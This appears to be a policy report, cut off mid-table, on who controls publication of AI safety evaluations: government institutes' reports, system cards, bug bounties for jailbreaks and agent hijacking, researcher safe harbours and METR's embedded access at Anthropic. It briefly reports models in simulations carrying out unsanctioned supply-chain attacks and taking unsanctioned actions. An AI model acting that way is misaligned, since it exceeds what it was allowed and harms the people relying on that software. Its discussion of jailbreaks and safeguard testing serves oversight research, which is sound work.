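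Redaction removes particular material, such as a working attack or the name of an unreleased product. Readers can trust what remains if the evaluator marks each gap and the contract defines narrowly what counts as secret. If the contract treats every test result as confidential, whoever holds the right to redact can block publication of all the results.

Delaying publication gives the developer time to fix a flaw before attackers hear of it, but findings about AI go out of date quickly. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute privately estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. By the time it published this figure in May, two new models had substantially exceeded the trend. There is no sign that a developer held the estimate back, but a contract that allowed a three-month delay could make a report just as out of date, and customers might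 have adopted the model by then.

Someone whose approval is required can block a report by not replying, without having to identify an error or a secret in it. Testers who know who must approve a draft may also soften it in advance, and readers of the published report have no way to see that.

An outright ban on publishing about a topic is harsher than selective publication but can be less misleading. Readers might take an evaluator's silence on nerve agents as good news if they know only that it "publishes selected results", but not if they know it may never publish on that topic.

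### How accurate reports can mislead

Suppose a government body tests 20 models and finds a serious weakness in eight. Whoever approves its reports releases only two of the reports on those eight, but all 12 reports on the other models. Two of the 14 published reports, or 14%, then describe a serious weakness, although the body found one in 40% of the models it tested. Checking the published reports for errors would not reveal the problem, because every one of them is correct.

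Selective publication can also make AI look more dangerous than it is. If an evaluator writes only about record-breaking models, readers will get an alarming picture of the average one. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, but it has published individual reports on few of them. By late October, it had devoted blog posts to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Chinese developers, but none to a Google model. Outsiders can't tell whether Google DeepMind objected, UK AISI found nothing remarkable, or it used the results only in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests.

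Readers can learn from a missing report only if evaluators normally publish their results. If an evaluator always reported within 60 days of a model's release, a missing report would be a warning. A government could get much of this benefit by publishing a list of completed tests once each model is released. The list would include the subjects covered and, where the government has withheld results, who decided to withhold them. It would not help attackers, and rivals would learn only that a test took place, which developers often announce themselves.

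### The joint reports of 2024

The two most detailed government reports on American models date from 2024. They cover Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which UK AISI and CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), jointly tested before release. The institutes published the Claude report four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and the o1 report 13 days after OpenAI released o1. The Congressional Research Service noted that the American agreements did not provide for such openness, so the institutes probably published by choice.

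Some of the Claude results were unflattering. In US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the American testers wrote that publicly available jailbreaks got round the built-in safeguards in most cases, and the British testers could also "routinely" get round them. The institutes added that other companies' safeguards had similar weaknesses, which was fair to Anthropic and made the finding easier for it to accept.

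UK AISI tested the model's biological abilities but wrote, without giving a reason, that it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". US AISI published its own biology results, which came from a public set of multiple-choice questions. Since both institutes tested the same model on the same subject, the British side, not Anthropic, probably decided to withhold the findings, although the company could have agreed different terms with each institute. The withheld findings may have been alarming, or they may have been unremarkable results from secret questions. Because UK AISI disclosed that it had withheld them, readers know that the American results are only part of the evidence.

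The institutes were open about many of the limits on their work. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) said they had tested Claude during a "limited period of access", though they did not say how many days that was. They gave the model a constant number of attempts at each task and spent much less than a human doing the same work would cost. They warned that users would probably find ways to get more out of the model and to bypass its safeguards more thoroughly.

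The disclosures about o1 matter more for interpreting the scores. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explained under "Limitations to Results" that OpenAI had supplied an early version that had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers adapted their software to help the model recover from errors. o1 then solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges at least once in ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best of the other models. Readers who know about the faults can treat 45% as a probable minimum for the finished product. The early version also lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release, which may be why the report, unlike the Claude report, doesn't cover safeguards.

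Both companies received the initial findings before they released their models. In their introductions, the institutes disclosed this but did not say whether the companies had read the draft reports, asked for changes or had the right to refuse publication.

### UK AISI's reports in 2026

UK AISI's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview describes the technical limits of the test well. AISI gave the number of attempts and the token limit, and warned that its simulated networks had no active defenders. But it disclosed less about its dealings with the developer than it had in 2024. It did not say how long it had the model, whether the safeguards were on, or whether Anthropic saw the findings or the draft before publication. It also left out the statement, used in both 2024 reports, that the results do not indicate whether a model is safe to release.

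This may be because much of the report is meant to help organisations protect themselves, with basics such as security updates and access controls. They can follow that advice without knowing the terms of UK AISI's access, but anyone judging the test's independence needs to know them.

UK AISI has since published findings that developers probably did not welcome. On 28 September it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Four days earlier, Politico had reported that the White House wanted new models kept from the institute, so UK AISI's access was already in doubt when it published. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack during the incident at the institute that July. These cases show that UK AISI can publish unwelcome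 findings despite depending on developers, but they don't show whether it left anything out to get its reports published.

The July incident also shows why a government's account can be more useful than a company's. The AI Security Institute named both models involved and reported how many unsanctioned actions each took. OpenAI, which heard about the incident on 3 August, described its own model's two actions and attributed the other 17 to "another lab". Anthropic later published its own account, but only the institute had tested both companies' models and could compare them first-hand.

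### Government tests in developers' own reports

Developers also describe government tests in their system cards, the reports they publish on a model's abilities and safety. In 2024 these descriptions were very brief. OpenAI wrote in the o1 system card that both institutes had evaluated a version of the model, but that their evaluations were "not included in this report". Anthropic likewise mentioned the joint test in the *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*. A company can gain credibility from letting a government test its model even if customers never learn the results. In these two cases customers could learn them because the institutes published their own reports.

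System cards have since become more informative. OpenAI gave UK AISI's tests of cyber safeguards their own section in the GPT-5.5 card, and disclosed in the GPT-5.6 card that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round. But the developer still writes the summary, so unless the government evaluator also publishes its results, readers can't tell whether the developer has left out a worse finding.

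CAISI is largely missing from these documents. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, points out that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none from CAISI. Transformer takes this as a sign that UK AISI is better at the work, which is plausible because it has far more money and staff. But CAISI clearly can find such flaws, since it found two serious ones in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, which OpenAI publicly credited to it. CAISI might have classified its later findings or given them only to officials, or the companies might have left them out.

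A developer can also change a system card after publishing it. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable. It listed this change in a public log, and government evaluators could keep similar logs. NIST updated its web page on the Chinese model Kimi K3 about three weeks after publishing it, but the page shows only the date of the update, not what changed.

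### The instruction to pause CAISI's reports

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented the new executive order. CAISI would continue testing models and sharing results with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the story, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The instruction came as concern grew in government that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons.

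These reasons justify only part of the pause. Officials met the order's 1 August deadline for finishing the framework, so a pause tied to implementation could have ended then. The fear of misuse is a good reason to withhold a working attack, but a much weaker reason to withhold a model's overall score or the fact that CAISI tested it. UK AISI had published scores for Mythos Preview in April without explaining how to repeat the model's attacks.

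There may also have been a struggle over who was in charge. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department had removed a section of its website about CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May, also without explanation.

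The administration did not publicly defend the pause. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort, with numerous agencies contributing to its success". She did not confirm that officials had given the instruction or give a reason for it.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's new role in testing and accepted that some findings might have to stay secret, but he asked the two men to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". His argument was mainly about competition. He wrote that published findings help American researchers improve their own tests, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in Chinese models help businesses avoid unsafe products.

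In August, Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask for the specific justification for blocking CAISI's reports (Khanna, 2026). He also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, since it had reportedly stopped publishing such results. The administration had told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to research this subject and publish evaluations "as appropriate". Protecting developers' secrets would not explain the omission, because anyone can ask a public chatbot about Chinese politics and publish the answer.

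American weapons testing shows why legislators care about public test reports even though they could, in principle, request the results in private. Congress gave the Pentagon's independent testing office responsibility for live-fire tests in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about how the Bradley armoured vehicle had performed. Public reports give outsiders a chance to notice when officials describe a test too favourably. The Pentagon has since ended its public test reports and faces similar objections from Congress, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

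### CAISI's ties to the White House

The three senior CAISI officials due to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to an October 2026 article in The Information that Reuters summarised. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

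An Associated Press article of 8 November, published by ABC News, described objections to the request that CAISI officials report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the executive branch might politicise decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons, or alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others told the news agency that closer ties could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

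The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. In a general statement, it said that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and that he would ensure that America continued to lead in AI.

None of these reports gives an example of officials changing a finding, so the concern is that the arrangement could let them. An informal arrangement makes interference harder to detect because it may leave no written order for Congress or a court to examine. CAISI is also poorly placed to resist pressure. The White House removed its director, Collin Burns, four days into the job in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST has since run it on an acting basis.

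The administration's case for closer ties has some support. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department's export controls took it offline, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. Decision-makers may be more likely to listen to testers who work near them. Still, the White House could receive CAISI's findings first without also controlling whether the public sees them. Cairncross had a part in both, and his office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI in September, so an embarrassing CAISI report could reflect badly on his policies.

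### Reports on models that anyone can download

An evaluator can download an open-weight model without signing a contract that would let the developer control the report. Reports on these models therefore offer a rough way to see how much developers influence what governments publish.

CAISI used this freedom well when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026. It ran the model on computers it had arranged itself, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check that it had set the model up properly, CAISI also repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests and compared its results with DeepSeek's. This served the same purpose as a developer's fact-check without giving the developer any power over the text.

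Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a less clear case. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the model's release but before the planned release of its weights. The evaluators wrote that the way the model was hosted had limited them to a selective set of tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. They still reported that Kimi K3 completed the simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

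The Kimi K3 assessment appeared more than six weeks after news of the pause. CAISI (2026) also published a 21-page assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, in July. The pause therefore did not stop all of CAISI's reports, although some press coverage described it in broad terms. Officials may have meant it to cover only American models, or they may have approved these two reports individually. NIST's list of CAISI updates includes reports on Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but CAISI appears to have published no comparable report devoted to an American model since the pause.

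The public therefore gets an uneven picture even if every report is accurate. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek compared three of its models with four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The text of the Kimi K3 assessment refers only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". On average, those models fully hijacked the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. The evaluators presented this as Kimi K3 performing worse, but a reader worried about cyberattacks might find the American result more alarming. The evaluators explained that they had switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, so ordinary users would not get the same help.

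The table compares four of the reports.

| Model and year | Did testers need the developer's cooperation? | What readers learn about the developer's role | Main limits disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Yes, for access before release | Anthropic received initial findings before release | Short access, unpublished British biology results |
| o1, 2024 | Yes, for access before release | OpenAI received initial findings before release | Short access, faults in an early version |
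| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Yes, because Anthropic had not released it to the public | Nothing about review | Token limit, no active defenders |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | Not after its release, though hosting restricted the tests | Nothing about review | Few tests, token limit, no active defenders |

The reports on Chinese models are not consistently more detailed. The Claude report is more than 40 pages long, about twice the length of the GLM-5.2 report, and the Kimi K3 assessment is a single web page. Testing with a developer's cooperation can produce more detail, because it may give testers deeper access.

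The reports on Chinese models tend to be more critical in tone. In 2024 the two institutes warned readers not to treat their comparisons as reliable rankings. A year later, NIST titled its announcement *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* and listed the ways DeepSeek trailed its American competitors. Lutnick called reliance on such models "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). But the American government wants its own companies to beat Chinese ones, which could explain the harsher tone whether or not DeepSeek had any say in publication. DeepSeek's models may also have had worse safeguards.

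It is impossible to separate these explanations because there are so few reports, and almost every downloadable model in them comes from China. A fairer comparison would be between CAISI's reports on American open-weight models and its reports on American closed models, using the same tests. Even that would miss any report that a developer or official had blocked. The existing cases do show that evaluators have sometimes published unwelcome findings about models that companies lent them voluntarily, as with Claude's safeguards in 2024. They also show that an evaluator that needs nothing from the developer can still stop reporting on a subject, as CAISI reportedly did on Chinese censorship.

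## Bug bounties and researcher access programmes

When Britain lost early access to American models in 2026, a minister lobbied to get it back. University researchers and freelance testers have nobody to lobby for them, and usually have to accept terms the developer wrote alone. Their two main official routes are bug bounties, which pay people who report faults that fit the bounty's rules, and researcher access programmes, which give approved applicants free credits, accounts or special access to a model.

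In the most detailed study of these arrangements, *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024), Harrington and Vermeulen examined six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with support from the Mozilla Foundation. They found that developers control who gets access and can therefore favour research that matches their own priorities or threatens them less commercially. Some terms have changed since, but the imbalance between developers and researchers remains. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues trace it to companies' control of the data, logs and model access that any evaluator needs.

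### What the programmes offer

OpenAI runs separate bounties for different kinds of fault. Its oldest covers ordinary software flaws and pays up to $100,000. In March 2026 it added a public bounty for safety problems that don't count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). For example, a tester could report that text planted by an attacker takes over someone else's AI agent and makes it leak private data, provided the attack works at least half the time. The safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, for which OpenAI periodically runs private bounties, each limited to a certain type of harm.

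OpenAI decides what each safety report earns, up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* puts the average payment at $500 for the safety bounty's first two reports and about $590 for the security bounty over three months.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction. Its public bounty runs on HackerOne, a platform that manages bounties for many companies. Under the policy it published there in May 2026, Anthropic pays for flaws in its infrastructure and code, but not for jailbreaks or harmful answers, which it asks people to report by email. It has used invitation-only bounties for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes one in which participants could attack classifiers that the company had not yet deployed. This is unusual,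 because most outsiders without government backing or a contract see a safeguard only after its release.

Google also pays people who report security flaws. In 2024 it gave security researchers some legal protection, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Quinn reported that it had extended its bounty to AI by March 2026. But *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a 2025 policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), said that company policies did not let researchers jailbreak Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude, even to look for threats to national security.

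Researcher access programmes reduce the cost of testing but rarely make it more thorough. OpenAI gives approved researchers up to $1,000 in credits, which last a year and work only on its public models. Anthropic has offered free credits for safety and alignment research, also without access to unreleased models. If a model costs $10 per million tokens, $1,000 buys 100 million tokens, the amount UK AISI allowed Mythos Preview for a single attempt at a simulated network. That would pay for a study of short questions and answers but not for a serious test of hacking ability.

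OpenAI also commissions work from a network of testers that it vets and selects. Some contribute as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026).

The table compares the terms stated in the announcements and policies of five OpenAI and Anthropic programmes.

| | OpenAI bio bounty (July 2026) | OpenAI safety bounty (March 2026) | Anthropic classifier bounty (2025) | Anthropic public bounty (May 2026) | OpenAI researcher access |
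|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Approved applicants | The public | Invited researchers, who could apply | The public, except people under US sanctions | Approved applicants in supported countries |
| What is in scope | Universal jailbreaks on a set biological challenge | Hijacked agents, leaked company secrets, evasion of account controls | Universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Research on safety and the effects of AI on society |
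| Which version | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's products | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with undeployed classifiers | Anthropic's products, including previews | Public models |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who judges a finding | Not stated | OpenAI's bounty teams | Not stated | Anthropic, at its sole discretion | Nobody, since OpenAI judges only the application |
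| Payment | $50,000, or less for a partial success | Up to $7,500 | Up to $25,000 | Varies, with $100 for some minor reports | Up to $1,000 in credits |
| When testers may publish | The agreement decides | Not stated | Not stated | After Anthropic's written confirmation | Under OpenAI's publication policy |

### One bounty from application to payment

OpenAI's biological bounty combines these terms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) describes a round that took applications from 23 April to 22 June 2026. OpenAI also invited people from its list of trusted biology testers. For the current round, OpenAI (2026) asks for a name, an affiliation and relevant experience, and applicants must already have a ChatGPT account. OpenAI does not explain how it chooses among applicants.

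Successful applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement and join the bounty's online platform. In the April round, the agreement covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications with OpenAI. Testers had to find a single prompt that made GPT-5.5 answer all five of OpenAI's biological safety questions in a new conversation without setting off the company's moderation. The round covered only GPT-5.5 running in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application.

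The first person to succeed would receive $25,000. OpenAI could pay smaller sums for partial successes but did not promise to. The published rules do not cover who checks the answers, how soon OpenAI pays or how a tester can appeal. A tester who thought OpenAI had wrongly rejected a result could not ask other experts to look at it without breaking the agreement.

In July OpenAI made the bounty permanent, moved it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the top reward. People who had applied for the GPT-5.5 round did not need to reapply. A permanent bounty is an improvement because any update to the model or its filters can weaken a safeguard, and testers can now look for new faults at any time.

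Paying only the first winner saves money but could discourage the best testers. Suppose an expert expects to spend 100 hours on the challenge and has a 5% chance of being the first to succeed. With a $25,000 prize, the expected reward is $1,250, or $12.50 an hour. Doubling the prize raises that to $25 an hour, still far less than a biosecurity specialist could earn elsewhere. Some people will take part anyway, for the challenge or the public good. If nobody wins, the safeguards may be strong, or too few skilled people may have tried hard enough.

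### Results that a bounty cannot produce

A bounty can prove that a safeguard has a hole, but it can't measure how often the safeguard fails. Suppose 200 testers make 50 attempts each and one attempt succeeds. The company could truthfully report a failure rate of 0.01%, even though the successful prompt might work almost every time for anyone who has it. To estimate a failure rate, a company has to run a fixed set of attacks that represents what it expects from real users, and count how many succeed.

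An all-or-nothing challenge also hides serious partial failures. In an early test described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 active participants tried to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic counted an attack as a universal jailbreak only if the model answered all ten in detail. An attack that got a dangerous answer to each question 80% of the time, independently, would be very useful to a criminal, but it would pass a ten-question challenge in only 11% of attempts (0.8^10) and a five-question one in 33% (0.8^5).

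The same calculation shows why results from different rounds are hard to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty* (2025) used ten questions on biology and chemistry, while the April 2026 round used five on biology. If more people had won in 2026, the cause could have been weaker safeguards or an easier challenge. The 2025 round also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions using several prompts. The April 2026 rules mention no fixed prize for this, even though a real attacker would have no reason to stick to one prompt.

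Many other findings fall outside the April round's rules:

- dangerous help with chemistry, hacking or anything else outside biology
- a failure in ChatGPT that does not occur in Codex Desktop
- safeguards that wrongly refuse a vaccine researcher's ordinary questions
- evidence that the model's answers would, or would not, help someone make a weapon.

The last of these matters most for judging the danger, but it requires a study of how much the model helps people rather than a test of whether someone can get past its safeguards.

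OpenAI could make the bounty more informative without changing the challenge. It could publish how many people took part, roughly how long they spent, and how many fully or partly succeeded. It could also pay a second tester who succeeds independently, because two people finding separate weaknesses suggests there are many more.

### How terms of service deter other tests

A researcher who wants to study something outside these programmes can buy an ordinary account, but the developer's terms of service apply to it, and a safety test can look just like misuse. For example, a researcher testing whether a model refuses to help with fraud might send it hundreds of requests for such help. An automated system that checks only the requests cannot distinguish this researcher from someone planning fraud.

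The Stanford brief argues that leading companies' terms in effect threaten such researchers with bans or even lawsuits. Harrington and Vermeulen likewise found that developers could suspend researchers' accounts because of their testing, and that few had adequate appeal procedures. These findings come from companies' policies, interviews and the Stanford researchers' own experience of testing, so they don't establish how many researchers have lost accounts. A rule can deter people even if companies seldom enforce it. A doctoral student whose thesis depends on one company's model may choose a safer topic to avoid losing access.

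Approved researchers get little protection from bans. OpenAI still holds researchers in its access programme to its usual policies, and tells anyone suspended by mistake to appeal through the help centre. Anthropic's separate programme, which gives credits to scientists, is stricter. Participants get no exemption from its usage policy, and the company acts when an organisation's prompts break the rules too often. A university laboratory running a legitimate safety test on its programme account could also lose access for its other projects.

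Developers have good reason not to exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher, since criminals would make the same claim. Checking applicants first is better. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentions verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, in which approved users may get adjusted safeguards. Through a similar programme for safety testers, the company could learn which accounts to expect unusual requests from.

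A tester whose account stays open may still get inaccurate results. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew a policy that had secretly limited how useful Claude Fable 5 was for AI research, after researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The policy did not target safety tests, but a tester who ran into a hidden limit would probably report that the model lacked the ability. Unlike a refusal, the limit would not be visible in the model's answers.

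### The safe-harbour proposals

In 2024, researchers proposed a safe harbour for AI testing, which is a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith and follow stated rules. It would legally protect researchers from lawsuits and technically protect their accounts from suspension. Testers need both protections because a company that promises not to sue can still end a study by closing an account. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March of that year.

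Software companies had already made such promises to people who look for security flaws. The Knight First Amendment Institute's article pointed out that those promises did not cover research into other safety problems, such as harmful answers. It also criticised Anthropic and Meta for reserving "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Because of that discretion, researchers who follow every rule still cannot know whether the company will keep its promise.

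Anthropic's public bounty policy still contained that clause in May 2026. In the policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow it, but account bans are not mentioned. It is unclear whether the promise covers jailbreaks, because the policy lists them as out of scope but invites people to report them by email.

Harrington and Vermeulen recommended a fast-track appeal for researchers whose accounts a company suspends. In the longer term, they wanted policymakers to create an access programme run by an independent intermediary. The intermediary would decide who qualifies, so a company could no longer turn down a project because the results might embarrass it. The intermediary would need funding, and developers would have to trust its vetting.

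The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* called for robust ways for third parties to disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. The need is greater than for ordinary software because one jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and a tester who reports it to only one company leaves the others exposed. Anthropic's policy lets researchers tell other organisations about similar flaws in their services, but a non-disclosure agreement as broad as the one in OpenAI's biological bounty could prevent this.

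HackerOne turned some of these ideas into a standard promise, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. According to HackerOne (2026), companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if someone else sues them over the work. The exemptions could protect researchers' accounts, but the announcement does not explicitly rule out bans.

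Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith and can't withdraw protection retroactively, which addresses the complaint about sole discretion. But companies must choose to adopt this safe harbour for AI, whereas HackerOne turns on its older one for security research by default in new programmes. Adopting the AI safe harbour also doesn't change what a bounty covers, so a company could promise not to sue over jailbreaks and still pay nothing for them.

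It is unclear whether any leading developer has adopted the protections for researchers that HackerOne announced. The announcement names Anthropic as a customer but lists no adopters, and the discretion clause in Anthropic's later policy conflicts with HackerOne's advice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have made a narrower promise by signing the European Union's Code of Practice, which commits them not to retaliate against outside evaluators who follow stated rules.

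A company's promise also can't bind prosecutors. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would no longer bring charges under the main federal hacking law over good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. American copyright law, which restricts breaking digital locks, is another legal risk. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee urged the US Copyright Office to extend its exemption for security research to AI safety, and in January 2026 HackerOne still listed such an exemption among the recommendations it supported.

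### When limits on scope and publication are justified

Most of the developers' reasons for a narrow scope are practical. Engineers can usually repair a software flaw and confirm that the repair works, but a jailbreak may come back in a slightly different form. OpenAI therefore considers reports outside its safety bounty's usual scope only if they show a direct path to harm and suggest a specific fix. It also does not pay for making a model swear or repeat what a search engine would find. Without such limits, staff could spend their time on thousands of trivial reports, which AI now makes very easy to write. Anthropic reserves the right to close false or theoretical reports that a scanner or an AI produced. It said it kept its 2025 bounty small so it could give testers timely feedback.

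These are good reasons for a company not to pay for every jailbreak. They don't justify punishing people who look for jailbreaks it won't pay for, because the company has to do little more than read a free report.

Secrecy is easiest to defend before the company has fixed a flaw. Publishing a prompt that defeats biological safeguards, along with the model's answers, could help someone make a weapon. The answers would remain dangerous after the fix, and nobody needs to publish them. But once the prompt has stopped working, other researchers could study it to see why the safeguard failed. Before publishing the prompt, the company should check that it doesn't work on its other models and give other developers time to check theirs.

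The existence of a flaw rarely needs as much secrecy as the method of exploiting it. If a tester published the sentence "One of 40 testers defeated the biological safeguards of GPT-5.5", attackers would gain almost nothing, but customers and officials would learn that the safeguards could fail. Under OpenAI's April agreement, which covers all findings, a tester would need permission to publish even that sentence, whether or not the flaw had been fixed.

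Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot under a contract that gave the company limited control over what outside researchers published. Groups at Stanford and Oxford, along with METR, each studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude. Anthropic could review their work only to check its accuracy and to protect users' privacy, the company's confidential information and information that could help people break its rules. The groups could otherwise publish results that were inconvenient for the company.

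In the pilot, Anthropic let the groups see most categories of prohibited requests, but altered or removed those that described how users got round its safeguards. This affected less than 5% of the categories in each study, and Anthropic told the researchers what it had changed and why. The company still had a lot of control, because it chose the three partners and its staff checked every output before sharing it. "Confidential information" could also cover a great deal, depending on how the contract defines it. The pilot was slow and expensive to run, so a bounty with hundreds of participants would need simpler rules.

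The simplest remedy would be a deadline after which testers could publish. Anthropic says in its public bounty policy that it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But testers must wait for its written confirmation before they reveal that a flaw exists, and the policy sets no date by which Anthropic must reply. If bounties adopted the European code's usual limit of 30 business days, a company would have about six weeks to repair a flaw. If it needed longer, the tester could disclose that the safeguard had failed but withhold the method until the company fixed the flaw.

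## Terms that give outside testers more control

A government wanting a better agreement with a developer could start from terms that companies have already accepted. Some of the most generous date from autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI took in embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators work for private organisations, but a public body could ask for the same terms.

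### METR at Anthropic

In October, six METR employees had company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. The company can't veto METR's reports, as Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publishing rights.

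The first big test of these promises came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

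METR's access still gave the public new information. In August, Anthropic had published a report saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR could compare the two versions only because it had read both, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

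METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR interviewed researchers and saw internal training metrics and test scores for unreleased models, but it did not ask to try those models itself. Its work was therefore closer to an audit than to the tests UK AISI runs.

Anthropic's announcement describes the redactions the company can require as narrow, but METR wrote that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information". Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so a right that broad could cover almost all of the evaluator's evidence. METR began collecting evidence on 12 August, two months before the announcement, so the November report may not show how the new terms will work in the long run.

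Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for the company that it could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

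Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that an evaluator's judgement is a poor basis for safety standards if it is published without the evidence behind it. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Two competent evaluators could therefore read the same evidence differently, and a reader who can't see that evidence has no way to choose between their judgements.

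### How METR's terms compare with earlier ones

METR usually states in its reports how much control the company had over them, so readers can compare the terms over time. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies, METR needed each company's approval to disclose that company's non-public information. The companies saw the public draft a week early, as a courtesy, but had no right to approve it.

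Anthropic had much stronger rights over a review dated 20 October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the company could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic had agreed to the review before it announced its new policy. It made no redactions, and METR changed only minor points after hearing Anthropic's comments.

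| Arrangement | The developer's rights before publication | Known result |
|---|---|---|
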